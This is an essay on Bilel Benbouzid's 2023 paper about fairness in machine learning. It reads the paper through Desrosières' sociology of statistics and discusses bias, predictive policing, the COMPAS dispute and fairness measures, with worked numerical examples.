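# Bilel Benbouzid on fairness in machine learning, seen through the sociology of statistics

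## The paper and the ideas about statistics behind it

*Fairness in machine learning from the perspective of sociology of statistics* (2023) is a conference paper by the French sociologist Bilel Benbouzid. Machine learning is the practice of fitting a computer program to past examples so that it can make predictions about new cases. Benbouzid studies researchers who try to keep such predictions from unfairly disadvantaging people, for instance by race or sex. He argues that these researchers make machine learning more scientific in an unexpected way, by giving up the idea that their numbers simply measure a reality that is already there. Following the statistician and historian Alain Desrosières, he calls this idea metrological realism.

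Benbouzid argues that once fairness is in question, developers of predictive programs cannot follow the familiar picture of science, in which a discipline matures by bringing its measurements closer to the facts and keeping its politics out. Companies and courts use these programs to choose whom to interview, lend to or release on parole. The programs learn from records of how a society has treated its members, and the resulting decisions change how it treats them. Developers therefore have to answer both for the reliability of the calculation and for the choices, some of them political, that went into it. Benbouzid calls this research on fairness FairML. It centres on the annual ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), where computer scientists meet lawyers, philosophers and social scientists.

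### Publication

Benbouzid is a lecturer in sociology at Université Gustave Eiffel and works in its LISIS laboratory, which studies science and innovation in society. The paper grew out of a two-day workshop that he and Ruta Binkytė-Sadauskienė organised for the Centre Internet et Société and LISIS in 2021 at Aivancity, a school in Cachan, near Paris. In December 2022 he edited an issue of *Statistique et Société*, a journal of the French Statistical Society, and three of its four articles came from the workshop. Benbouzid (2022) explains in *Introduction au dossier « Équité en apprentissage automatique »* that he chose contributions that examined the field from a distance over ones that added to it.

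His own article in that issue, *L'équité dans la machine* (2022), is the French version of the paper. The issue also included work by people closer to statistical practice. Philippe Besse compared fairness methods on a small credit dataset and asked what the European Union's AI Act would require of statisticians. Arthur Charpentier and Laurence Barry wrote on insurance, where people have long argued about fair classification. Gilbert Saporta, a pioneer of the French school of data analysis, ended his survey by declaring that we cannot expect algorithms to correct inequalities. Benbouzid replied in the introduction that FairML researchers disagree on exactly this point, and that some see AI systems more as an opportunity for social justice than as a danger to it.

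The English version followed six months later at FAccT, held in Chicago from 12 to 15 June 2023. Its readers were the researchers whose habits Benbouzid was describing, rather than the statisticians who had read the earlier version.

### Desrosières on the reality of statistics

Desrosières, who died in 2013, spent his career at INSEE, the French national statistical institute, and became a historian and sociologist of statistics. Milewski and Sterdyniak, in *An hommage to Alain Desrosières, statistician, sociologist, historian and philosopher of statistics*, call him "the troubled conscience of official statistics in France". He started from the idea that people can't count things without first agreeing which of them to treat as equivalent, an agreement known as a convention. This idea had roots in statistical practice. Desrosières (2011), in *The Economics of Convention and Statistics*,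 points out that four of the six founders of the French school known as the economics of conventions had a strong background in statistics and worked at INSEE.

Desrosières gave his fullest account of what he meant by metrological realism in *How Real Are Statistics?* (2001), an essay in the journal *Social Research*. He begins with two things statisticians like to say, that figures should "reflect reality" and that they should approximate it as closely as possible. These demands differ because a reflection is a different kind of thing from the object it reflects, whereas an approximation differs from its object only by an error, which better work can reduce. Desrosières then separates four attitudes, each with its own vocabulary and test of what counts as real. His examples come from business statistics, but the same four attitudes apply to the unemployment rate, which most readers know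 better.

The first is metrological realism, which holds that the object of a statistic is as real as the height of a mountain and exists whether or not anyone measures it. Statisticians who take this view speak of accuracy, bias and sampling error. Desrosières traces it to eighteenth-century astronomers and mathematicians, who took many independent observations of the same body and found that the errors scattered around a central value in a regular way. They took that regularity as evidence that a real position lay behind the readings. Survey sampling applied the method to human populations. Suppose that interviewers question a random sample of 10,000 people in the labour force and find 800 out of work. The estimated unemployment rate *p* is 8 per cent. Its standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *n* is the sample size, is about 0.27 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval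 runs from roughly 7.5 to 8.5 per cent. The calculation makes sense only if a true rate exists. Desrosières calls this ideal the "lost paradise" of the social sciences, because statisticians aspire to it while knowing that their objects lack some of the properties it assumes.

Accountants have another kind of realism, the kind people mean when they call a colleague realistic. A company's books mix amounts that someone can verify, such as cash in hand, with prudent guesses, such as the value of a loan that the borrower may never repay. The books are judged by whether they balance. National accountants in France adopted this test in the 1950s and 1960s, and quarrelled with sampling statisticians who thought some of their estimates slapdash. The accountants replied that policymakers needed a complete table, and that a poor estimate constrained by the other entries was better than none. An official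 preparing next year's budget treats unemployment in the same way. Everyone of working age must be employed, unemployed or outside the labour force, and the three totals must add up to the working-age population. If the survey figure conflicts with payroll records, the official adjusts the entries until the totals agree.

Users of statistics treat the database as reality. An economist downloads thirty years of unemployment rates, finds that wages rise more slowly when unemployment is high, as theory predicts, and trusts the series because the results are coherent, without considering how an interviewer coded a doubtful answer in 1998. Desrosières describes a "metadata paradox" in which statisticians ought to give users full documentation of how they produced the figures, but many users would rather not have it because footnotes weaken an argument.

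The fourth attitude, constructivism, questions the definition of unemployment itself. By the International Labour Organization's standard, the unemployed are people who had no paid work in the survey week, not even an hour, who could start a job soon and who have recently looked for one. A student who worked a two-hour supermarket shift that week therefore counts as employed, and someone who has given up looking doesn't count as unemployed. Governments, employers, unions and statisticians negotiated those boundaries, and moving them can shift the rate by far more than the half-point of sampling error above. Robert Salais and colleagues traced the category's history in their 1986 study *L'invention du chômage* (the invention of unemployment). Once "long-term unemployed" is an official category, job centres run programmes for it and people move up or down the queue accordingly. In this sense,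 Desrosières writes, statistical work partly establishes the reality it describes, because it supplies the language in which people act on it.

He declined to rank the four. Each suits a particular stage of the work, and statisticians mix them mostly without noticing. Constructivism tends to appear during controversy or rapid change and seldom comes from philosophical conviction. A companion article in the journal *Genèses* the same year expresses the tension in its title, which translates as "Between metrological realism and conventions of equivalence".

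Benbouzid uses the idea more boldly than its source does. In the French version, he writes that the constructivist view is now taking the place of the realist one, and that their cohabitation within FairML seems quite new. According to Desrosières, official statisticians had lived with that cohabitation for decades. His remark about controversy fits FairML much better, since the field grew up amid public accusations that algorithms were racist and sexist. But it also suggests a difficulty for Benbouzid, who needs the change to last. If statisticians turn to constructivism while a definition is in dispute, they may well go back to realism once the dispute is settled.

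### Neutrality and objectivity

Statisticians had practical reasons for keeping their conventions out of sight. The American historian Theodore Porter explained them in *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the source of Benbouzid's picture of the classical statistician. Porter argues that officials and experts adopt strict quantitative rules when their position is weak and outsiders distrust them. A decision based on personal judgement can be attacked as favouritism, while anyone who applies a fixed rule should get the same answer. His best-known case is the US Army Corps of Engineers. From 1936 the law allowed federal flood-control projects only where benefits exceeded costs, and railways, electric utilities and rival agencies attacked the Corps's calculations. In response, its engineers turned loose estimates into an increasingly uniform cost-benefit procedure. French state engineers also calculated,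 but they belonged to a secure elite and kept more room for discretion. Benbouzid takes from Porter the lesson that, since the nineteenth century, the value of neutrality has driven the growth of statistics far more than the value of truth.

Neutral numbers have also served people outside government. A review of Desrosières' last book in La Vie des idées (2014), again citing Porter, notes that trade unionists and social reformers used figures on working-class living conditions as a counterweight to power. Numbers that seem impartial are most useful to people with little authority of their own. This is a difficulty for anyone who welcomes the end of neutrality, and it is relevant to the "reasonable partiality" that Benbouzid sees replacing it.

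Benbouzid draws on two historians of science, Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison, for the kinds of objectivity. In their book *Objectivity* (2007), they study the pictures in scientific atlases from the eighteenth century to the twentieth. The earliest ideal they describe is truth-to-nature. Carl Linnaeus wanted botanical plates to show the typical form of a plant. The artist therefore left out a specimen's torn leaf or odd petal, and knowing what to leave out was part of the naturalist's skill.

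Under mechanical objectivity, that skill is a danger. The British physicist Arthur Worthington spent years drawing the splashes of falling drops, which he saw by the light of a brief flash, and he drew them as symmetrical. When he photographed them in the 1890s, the photographs showed ragged splashes. Worthington realised that he had been discarding the irregular ones as accidents. The remedy was to let the apparatus and a fixed procedure make the picture, flaws included, to keep the observer's expectations out of it.

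Trained judgement emerged in the twentieth century, when specialists found that untouched images were often of little use to people who had not learned to read them. In 1941, Frederic and Erna Gibbs published an atlas of brain-wave recordings to train the reader's eye. No simple rule separated an epileptic recording from a normal one, but a practised reader could quickly tell them apart.

In the French version, Benbouzid applies the later two ideals to machine learning. Ordinary developers treat bias as an error and try to remove every trace of subjectivity, which he counts as mechanical objectivity. FairML tends towards trained judgement, which he calls a specific form of objectivity. Daston and Galison use the word "objectivity" more carefully. In their history, truth-to-nature comes before objectivity, and trained judgement supplements it.

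### Terms from machine learning

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as "high risk" and "low risk". Developers build it from training data, a collection of past cases with known answers. Those answers are the ground truth. The classifier learns to reproduce them, and developers then score it by how well it matches the answers for other cases they held back.

Suppose a court wants to know which of 1,000 released defendants will commit another crime. Nobody has a list of all crimes, but the police record arrests, so the developers use re-arrest as the ground truth. These invented figures show one possible result.

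| | Re-arrested | Not re-arrested | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 210 | 140 | 350 |
| Not flagged | 90 | 560 | 650 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of the whole group that has the outcome, here 300 of 1,000, or 30 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the outcome, 210 of 350, or 60 per cent. Recall is the share of people with the outcome whom the classifier flags, 210 of 300, or 70 per cent. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom it flags, 140 of 700, or 20 per cent.

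All four figures depend on the arrest record, and none refers directly to crime. A metrological realist would treat arrests as crimes measured with some error. A constructivist would ask who decided that an arrest could stand for a crime, and what happens to the record when the police patrol some districts more than others. Many developers do neither. They download a dataset, check that the scores on it are good, and carry on. This looks more like the attitude of Desrosières' economist with the thirty-year series than like metrological realism. Benbouzid notes that most neural-network systems have no specific protocol for collecting data. He thinks this makes it easier for data scientists to take a constructivist view, but it could as easily leave them with no view at all.

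### The French and English versions

The thesis is the same in both languages, but some of the wording changed. The English abstract in the French journal referred to "exercised judgement" and a "reasonably biased" justification by the machine's designer. The 2023 paper replaced these with "trained judgment", which is Daston and Galison's own term, and "reasonably partial". The second correction matters more because "biased" suggests a fault, whereas "partial" can mean either taking a side or seeing only part of the whole, and Benbouzid uses both senses in his argument.

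The English bibliography is also longer. Its additions include "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), in which the American statistician Leo Breiman contrasted colleagues who assume a model of how nature produced the data with others who treat that mechanism as unknown and judge a method by its predictions. Breiman sided largely with the second camp. If he described it correctly, machine learning researchers had stopped claiming to represent how the world works long before anyone raised fairness at FAccT, and they remained realists only in trusting the recorded answers.

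Ben Hutchinson and Margaret Mitchell's "50 Years of Test (Un)fairness" (2019) challenges the claim of novelty more strongly. It shows that specialists in educational and employment testing proposed mathematical definitions of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, and that some of these were identical to definitions machine-learning researchers later devised. It also shows that the specialists never agreed on a single definition.

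Abeba Birhane and colleagues, in "The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics" (2022), read four years of papers from FAccT and a sister conference. They judged that most of the papers paid largely shallow attention to marginalised groups. Benbouzid describes FairML researchers as constantly examining the political position from which they work, but Birhane's team found much less of this in the papers than his description suggests.

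## How fairness research formed and made bias a political question

Benbouzid attributes the political awareness he sees in FairML to its founders' background in privacy research. He writes that privacy researchers put fairness on the scientific agenda and already had a way of working that suited it. In their field, philosophers asked which values a computer system promotes, computer scientists tried to turn ideas such as privacy into mathematics, and the two groups constantly exchanged ideas.

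### The founders and the conference

Benbouzid names three pioneers, all women, and credits each with a different virtue. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, known for arguing that privacy depends on context, represents openness to philosophy. She also helped build free software such as TrackMeNot, which protects people from profiling based on their web searches. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork represents mathematical rigour. In 2006 she and her colleagues published the work behind differential privacy, which adds random noise to statistics so that they reveal almost nothing about any one person. Her standing helped make fairness a recognised specialty. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney represents political commitment. After developing methods for anonymising data, she showed in 2013 that online searches for names common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements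 suggesting an arrest record.

The workshop series Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML) began in 2014. An annual conference followed in 2018 and later took the name FAccT.

This history leaves out people who came to fairness by another route. Fahimi, Russo and colleagues interviewed European computer scientists for *Articulation Work and Tinkering for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2024), including some who had worked on fairness before 2015. These early researchers remembered trying to interest colleagues who cared mainly about efficiency and handling ever larger datasets. One had searched the web for "fair analytics" and found only job fairs for analysts. They won their colleagues over with a biased dataset and a computational problem. If FairML also grew out of their work, some of its members never acquired the habits that Benbouzid traces to privacy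 research.

### Two meanings of bias

Benbouzid presents Nissenbaum and Batya Friedman, a specialist in building moral values into software design, as the first to treat bias in computing as a question of values. In "Bias in Computer Systems" (1996), they called a system biased if it systematically and unfairly discriminated against some people in favour of others. They distinguished three kinds of bias by origin.

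Preexisting bias comes from the people who shape the system, whether or not they are aware of it. An employer who distrusts mothers might ask for a hiring program that penalises career breaks. Technical bias comes from putting the world into a form a computer can process, for example by assigning numbers to qualities or dividing a continuous scale into classes. The hiring program might reject an applicant who scores 69 and accept one who scores 70, though no employer could tell them apart. Emergent bias appears only after the design is finished, when the conditions in which the system is used change. If schools start to mark more generously, a program tuned to the old grades will favour recent school leavers.

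This definition includes unfairness, whereas a statistician can call bathroom scales biased simply because they always read two kilograms too high. Machine learning developers adopted the statistician's meaning and usually define bias as a gap between the model and the ground truth.

According to Benbouzid, FairML researchers cannot treat bias this way, because an unequal society produced the ground truth, technical systems helped to structure it, and people with different interests read it differently. Bias then becomes a social norm, and developers have to choose between using the system to change society and leaving things as they are. He thinks the best they can do is avoid taking sides unknowingly. The sociologist Florian Jaton, whom Benbouzid cites, makes a similar point about labels in *Ground Truths Are Human Constructions*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Jaton argues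 that algorithms largely retrieve what people have already supplied and defined, and he proposes that social scientists and computer scientists work together to describe how people made each ground truth.

Benbouzid is most convincing when the records are accurate. Suppose a bank's files correctly show that women repaid loans less often than men because employers had paid them less. A model that reproduces this pattern makes no error, and more data would only confirm it. Whether the bank should lend on that basis is a question of justice. But records can also be wrong, and then the statistician's meaning of bias still applies. Gilbert Saporta keeps both meanings in *Équité, explicabilité, paradoxes et biais*, listing statistical bias alongside societal and cognitive bias.

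### Predictive policing

Benbouzid's main example is PredPol, an American company whose software forecast where crimes would happen so that police could patrol there. In an article Benbouzid cites, Jeffrey Brantingham, one of the software's developers, accepted that bias enters the data through the interactions between police, the public and offenders that lead to crime reports. He also accepted that biased forecasts can feed back into the training data and make the inequality worse.

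Suppose, for example, that two districts, North and South, each have exactly 100 crimes a week. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol records five crimes a week wherever it goes. For historical reasons, six patrols start in North and four in South. Every Sunday the program forecasts more crime in the district with more recorded crime, and the commander moves one patrol there.

| Week | Patrols, North | Patrols, South | Crimes recorded, North | Crimes recorded, South | North's share of the record |
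|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 2 | 7 | 3 | 35 | 15 | 70% |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 40 | 10 | 80% |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 45 | 5 | 90% |

Crime is equal in the two districts throughout, but by the fourth week a crime in North is nine times as likely to enter the record as a crime in South. Because the program's forecast comes true every week, a developer who scores it against the record will think it works well and grow more confident as the data accumulate. Even if the commander had matched patrols to the recorded shares, the original six-to-four split would have lasted indefinitely.

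Harini Suresh and John Guttag, in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (2019), object to the common remark that "data is biased" because it treats data as a fixed object, separate from the process that produced it. Benbouzid cites a survey by Ninareh Mehrabi and colleagues that describes this process as a cycle, in which data shape the algorithm, the algorithm shapes what users do, and users produce new data.

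He concludes that greater methodological rigour will never eliminate such biases, because critics of these systems object to the point of view built into them, however carefully the data are collected. The example supports only part of this. Anyone who divides recorded crimes by patrols gets five per patrol in both districts every week and can see that the record is misleading. This ordinary statistical correction assumes a true crime rate that exists apart from the record. Without that metrological realism, nobody could say that the forecasts were distorted.

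The calculation leaves other questions open. Patrols detect street drug dealing more easily than wage theft, so someone has to decide which offences the map should show. Someone also has to decide what the police should do with an accurate forecast, since extra patrols may protect residents or harass them. These choices are political in Benbouzid's sense, and they would remain even after a statistician had corrected the record.

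### The double demand

Benbouzid calls the attitude of FairML researchers "de facto constructivist". These researchers ask both how well a model's predictions match reality and how reality changes when people act on them. He says "de facto" because he thinks the problem of fairness forces this attitude on them. He doesn't suppose that they have read Desrosières and changed their philosophy.

Benbouzid writes that this places two demands on researchers at FAccT. They have to supply mathematical arguments with explicit axioms and proofs, and they have to practise reflexivity by examining the social and political position from which they choose a topic, frame a problem and design an algorithm. Reflexivity leads them towards what the American scholar Donna Haraway called situated knowledge, the thesis that all knowledge comes from a particular position, which the knower should declare. Benbouzid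 considers it rare in the history of science for the same people to meet both demands at the same time and place.

Some prominent work fits his description. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), a group that included computer scientists, used ideas from the social study of technology to name five "traps" that designers of fair algorithms can fall into. One, the Ripple Effect Trap, is the failure to see how a new technology changes the behaviour of the people and institutions around it. But in 2018 Green and Hu complained in *The Myth in the Methodology* that the field still relied on historical data as an accurate and neutral picture of the world. Neither paper can show what most researchers do.

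### Evidence from the field

As evidence that computer scientists demand reflexivity, Benbouzid cites *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), by Laufer, Jain and colleagues. They classified 224 FAccT publications from 2018 to 2021 and sent a questionnaire to 918 authors, reviewers and organisers. They took their idea of reflexivity from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who wanted researchers to study themselves with the tools they use on others. The five authors therefore declared their politics, all liberal, progressive or left-wing, and said their backgrounds had shaped their questions.

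Their results are less favourable to him. When they asked which further values FAccT research should take up, reflexivity was among the answers, so at least one respondent thought the field had too little of it. Respondents gave the conference an average of 3.95 out of 5 for exposing them to other disciplines, which supports Benbouzid's claim that there is a real exchange between disciplines. But their written comments described a split between technical researchers, social scientists and activists. One had heard people speak of engineers with "true disdain", while others thought that technical work left its mathematical assumptions unexamined. Only 60 people (6.5 per cent) replied, and those with strong opinions may have been the most likely to do so.

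The publications relied heavily on existing datasets. Laufer's team found that 75 of the 224 used one, most often one of three public datasets on income, reoffending and credit, while only 23 used original empirical data. Researchers who download a dataset can still question how it was made, but they have less occasion to do so than those who had to decide what to record.

In *The Forgotten Margins of AI Ethics*, Birhane, Ruane and colleagues (2022) analysed 526 papers published between 2018 and 2021 at FAccT and its sister conference AIES, and graded how seriously each dealt with the unequal effects of algorithms on different groups. Forty per cent did not mention such effects, and another 31 per cent mentioned them without significant discussion. Many papers used data on COMPAS, a program that scores American defendants' risk of reoffending. Most of these looked for fairer predictions without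 asking how the data were produced or what counts as reoffending in a country that polices some groups more heavily.

The team saw signs of improvement. Across both conferences, the share of papers that ignored unequal effects fell from 61 per cent in 2018 to 29 per cent in 2021. Much of that change came from AIES, which had started from a worse position. FAccT did better than AIES, as Benbouzid would expect, but 22 per cent of its papers in 2021 still did not discuss who might be harmed. Its share had been 12 per cent in 2018, when the conference was very small, then 32 per cent in 2019 and 28 per cent in 2020.

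The grades reflect the team's own political judgement. For instance, the team marked a paper on affirmative action as "inadequate" because it set aside past injustice. Two people graded 91 per cent of the papers and agreed closely, with a Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) above 0.9 on all three of the team's scales. This shows that they applied a shared convention consistently, but someone with different politics could have defined the categories differently.

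A narrower study poses a stronger challenge to Benbouzid because it depends less on judgements about what good politics looks like. In *An Empirical Analysis of Racial Categories in the Algorithmic Fairness Literature*, Abdu, Pasquetto and Jacobs (2023) examined how 60 full-length FAccT papers from 2018 to 2020 that dealt with fairness and mentioned race defined racial groups, and whether they gave a reason. Racial categories are a clear example of what Desrosières called a convention.

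Only 24 of the 60 papers used specific categories, and they used 14 different schemes. The most common scheme divided people into Black and white. None used the exact scheme of the United States census, and only three explained how they had classified people of mixed race. Thirteen of the 60 papers, including nine of these 24, gave some reason for their choice. The reasons were often practical, such as an algorithm that accepted only two groups. In a 2018 paper, Dwork and her colleagues had no sensitive information in one dataset, so they used its first two-valued variable instead. That is reasonable for testing a mathematical method, but it treats race as interchangeable with any other column of data.

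Fourteen schemes in 24 papers is good evidence that researchers make these categories rather than find them, but weak evidence that they think about this as they work. One person did all the coding, and the sample ends in 2020, so practice could have changed since. Critics had raised the matter early. Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes, in *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018), urged fairness researchers to be reflexive about race, and Alex Hanna and colleagues, in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (2019), complained that the field adopted racial categories with little attention to their history. Mickel (2024), in *Racial/Ethnic Categories in AI and Algorithmic Fairness*, still found that researchers paid little attention to justifying the categories they used. Chien, Bergman and colleagues (2024), in *(Unfair) Norms in Fairness Research*, reviewed 139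 FAccT and AIES papers from 2018 to 2022 and criticised their widespread use of binary categories such as Black and white or male and female.

Published papers don't show why researchers took these shortcuts, so in 2022 Fahimi and colleagues interviewed ten senior computer scientists for an hour or more each. They quote Benbouzid's account of the two demands, and their interviewees felt both. One described the new priority of ethics as a paradigm shift. Another, a Belgian professor who had helped to start the field, took a position close to pure metrological realism: computer scientists should concentrate on correcting the "distorted vision" in the data and leave political questions to others.

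Several interviewees wanted to do more socially informed work but lacked the time, staff or money. A Dutch professor sent doctoral students, without formal training, to partner organisations for "short ethnographic studies" that lasted a few days. A German researcher who meant to study how users saw a system asked his colleagues to stand in for the users. Fahimi's team concluded that researchers stay with computational methods largely because those methods fit their grants, their students' skills and the journals and conferences that advance careers. Ten interviewees cannot represent the field, especially since most were linked to one European project and they published mainly at computing conferences. Still, if the team is right, the problem of fairness does not by itself force researchers to become constructivists, because they can meet the second demand superficially and continue as before.

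*Disclosure without Engagement* (Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas, 2025) is the most direct test so far. It reviewed FAccT's positionality statements, the passages in which authors describe their own backgrounds, and found that authors disclosed who they were but reflected little on how it affected their research. It recommends support for researchers whose disciplines have no tradition of reflexive practice. FAccT's author guide, updated in August (FAccT, 2026), now lists the statements among the sections at the end of a paper. But authors must leave them out of the version they submit, because they could reveal who wrote it, so reviewers judge the research without knowing the authors' backgrounds.

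Benbouzid could answer these criticisms from his own text. He follows the controversies at the forefront of research and does not try to count typical papers. He calls the coexistence of realism and constructivism a fragile tension, and he admits that FairML has some way to go before its researchers openly treat their categories as conventions. He could add that the critics belong to the field, since Abdu and her colleagues presented their findings at the same conference as his own paper, and Laufer's, Birhane's and Schroeder's teams also published at FAccT.

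This answer supports the claim that FairML examines itself as a community, but not Benbouzid's stronger claim that the same people do both the mathematics and the self-examination. In most of the evidence, some researchers prove theorems while others criticise the categories, a division of labour much more common in the history of science than what he describes. The phrase "de facto constructivism" can hide this difference. It could mean only that researchers care what their systems do to people, which is true of almost anyone who works on fairness, including the Belgian professor. If it means that they treat their own categories as choices and defend them, only nine of the 24 papers in Abdu's sample that used specific racial categories even began to do so.

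## The fairness measures, from 2012 to 2022

Benbouzid's main evidence for a turn away from realism is the measures that FairML researchers have proposed for deciding whether a program is fair. He arranges them so that each one fixes a fault in the one before and leaves more to human interpretation. The order in which researchers published them is different, and it makes it easier to see which measure was a reply to which.

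### Individual fairness

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), presented at a conference in 2012, began by criticising statistical parity. A program satisfies statistical parity if it gives the favourable decision to the same share of each group. Dwork's team pointed out that a firm hostile to a minority could easily comply. If it had to interview equal shares of minority and majority applicants, it could invite the strongest majority applicants and the weakest minority ones, then cite the poor interviews as a reason to hire nobody from the minority.

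They proposed that a program should treat similar people similarly. The program gives each person *x* a set of probabilities *M*(*x*), such as an 80 per cent chance of an interview and a 20 per cent chance of rejection. It is fair if, for every two people *x* and *y*,

*D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*).

*d* is the distance between the two people for the task at hand, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1 (a very large one). *D* is the difference in how the program treats them. When only two decisions are possible, *D* can be the gap between their chances of getting the favourable one.

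Suppose an employer judges similarity by education and experience, as in an example in *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), and places two applicants 0.1 apart. If one has an 80 per cent chance of an interview and the other 60 per cent, the gap of 0.2 is larger than the distance between them, so the program is unfair. If the employer decides that the second applicant's three years of caring for a parent don't count as experience, the distance could rise to 0.3, and the same program would be fair.

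Benbouzid emphasises that someone has to make this choice, and that it is political and depends on context. He quotes a passage in which Dwork's team expect a regulator to impose the distance or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and say that it should be public and open to revision. But in the same passage they say that the distance "expresses ground truth", and they bring in society's agreement only where ground truth is unavailable. Later in the paper they imagine an unknown "right metric" that a panel of experts could help to recover. This is close to metrological realism, with similarity as the thing to be measured.

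Their inequality also generalises the one that defines differential privacy, which supports Benbouzid's account of where the field came from. He adds a worry from the doctoral thesis of the French management researcher Jean-Marie John-Mathews that if developers use a neural network to determine the distances, nobody may be able to explain in ordinary terms what counts as similar.

### COMPAS and the impossibility theorem

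In May 2016 the American news organisation ProPublica reported that the COMPAS risk scores for criminal defendants were biased against Black people. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the evidence from Broward County, Florida. The reporters compared 7,214 defendants' scores with their arrests over the next two years, and counted anyone with a medium or high score as flagged. Their tables give these results for the two largest groups.

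| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| Recall | 72% | 52% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |

ProPublica stressed the last row. Among defendants with no new arrest, Black people were almost twice as likely as white people to have been flagged. Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that precision was roughly equal, so a flag meant much the same for either group.

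Some of these figures were wrong. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), a processing error had left too many reoffenders in the data, and correcting it lowered the overall base rate from 45.1 to 36.2 per cent. The correction also changed precision but had little effect on the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main complaint still held. Finding and fixing such a mistake fits a realist view of statistics, but the correction couldn't settle whether a court should care more about precision or about false positives.

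Benbouzid writes that researchers have proved that no model can satisfy both sides' measures at once. He sorts the group measures into separation, which he describes as equal recall; sufficiency, which he describes as equal precision; and independence, which is statistical parity. The claim is false under those descriptions of separation and sufficiency. A tool that assesses 100 people in each of two groups can serve as a counterexample.

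| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged and reoffend | 40 | 16 |
| Flagged but do not reoffend | 10 | 4 |
| Precision | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| Recall | 40 of 50 = 80% | 16 of 20 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 10 of 50 = 20% | 4 of 80 = 5% |

Precision and recall are equal across groups A and B, although the base rates differ and the tool makes mistakes. The conflict appears only when false positive rates must also match, as separation in the strict sense requires. Someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

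The tool also fails sufficiency in the strict sense. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) defines this as also requiring that the people the tool clears reoffend at the same rate in each group. Here 10 of the 50 cleared people in A reoffend (20 per cent), but only 4 of the 80 in B do (5 per cent).

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova found the equation behind the conflict. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied a criterion that came from educational and psychological testing, and in a revised version the next year Chouldechova wrote the relationship as

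false positive rate = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision)/precision] × recall,

where *p* is the base rate. For group A this gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. If precision and recall are equal and the tool is imperfect, a difference in *p* has to show up in the false positive rate. A developer could bring A's rate down to 5 per cent without changing its precision, but recall would have to fall to 20 per cent, and the tool would miss 40 of the 50 reoffenders in A.

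Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved the more general theorem that Benbouzid cites. It covers probability scores, of which yes-or-no flags are a special case. The first condition is calibration within groups, which means, for example, that 30 per cent of the people in each group with a score of 0.3 should reoffend. The other two conditions are that the average score of reoffenders is the same in both groups, and that the average score of people who don't reoffend is also the same in both groups.

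The proof uses *x* for the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* for the average score of those who do, in both groups. Calibration makes the scores in each group add up to the number of people who reoffend. In the example above, that gives 50*x* + 50*y* = 50 for group A and 80*x* + 20*y* = 20 for group B. The only solution is *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which means perfect prediction. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be the same and other solutions would exist. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that the conditions can hold approximately only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

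The theorem is good evidence for part of Benbouzid's argument. A court can't decide which condition to give up by collecting more data or using better methods, and Chouldechova writes that fairness is "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". But the theorem applies to outcomes as recorded, whether or not arrests are a good record of crime, so someone can accept it and remain a metrological realist.

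### Equality of opportunity

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, chose a side. Moritz Hardt had also worked on individual fairness with Dwork. Their stricter measure, equalised odds, is separation in the strict sense. Among people with the same actual outcome, the decision must not depend on the group. With *Ŷ* for the decision, *Y* for the outcome and *G* for the group, it requires

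Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = A, *Y* = *y*) = Pr(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = B, *Y* = *y*)

for both *y* = 0 and *y* = 1. Equality of opportunity requires this only for *y* = 1, the favourable outcome. People who would repay a loan, for instance, should have the same chance of getting one whichever group they belong to.

In a court, the favourable outcome is that a person does not reoffend, so equality of opportunity requires people who will not reoffend to have the same chance of being cleared in both groups. The tool above fails this test despite its equal recall, because it clears 40 of 50 such people in A (80 per cent) but 76 of 80 in B (95 per cent). This is easy to miss in Benbouzid's gloss, which doesn't specify whose recall has to be equal.

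Hardt and colleagues showed how to correct a program after training, if necessary by making some decisions at random. For the tool above, a developer could leave group A alone, cancel 4 per cent of the flags in B and flag 16 per cent of the people there whom the tool had cleared. On average, recall in B would stay at 80 per cent and the false positive rate would rise to 20 per cent, so the tool would satisfy equalised odds. But precision in B would fall to 50 per cent, with twelve more people wrongly flagged, and nobody in A would be better off. Hardt's team hoped that these drawbacks would push decision-makers to collect better information about the group they predicted worst.

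Benbouzid accepts that Hardt had mathematical reasons for preferring equality of opportunity, chiefly that it reduces accuracy less than statistical parity does, but he suggests three political reasons as well. First, a competent data scientist achieves calibration anyway, so it does nothing to bring morality into the machine. Second, equality of opportunity is specific to the task, so it involves the developer and the user in understanding and refining the model. Third, statistical parity can look like the opposite of fairness because it treats groups differently to compensate for their differences, which is a kind of affirmative action with no principle of merit behind it.

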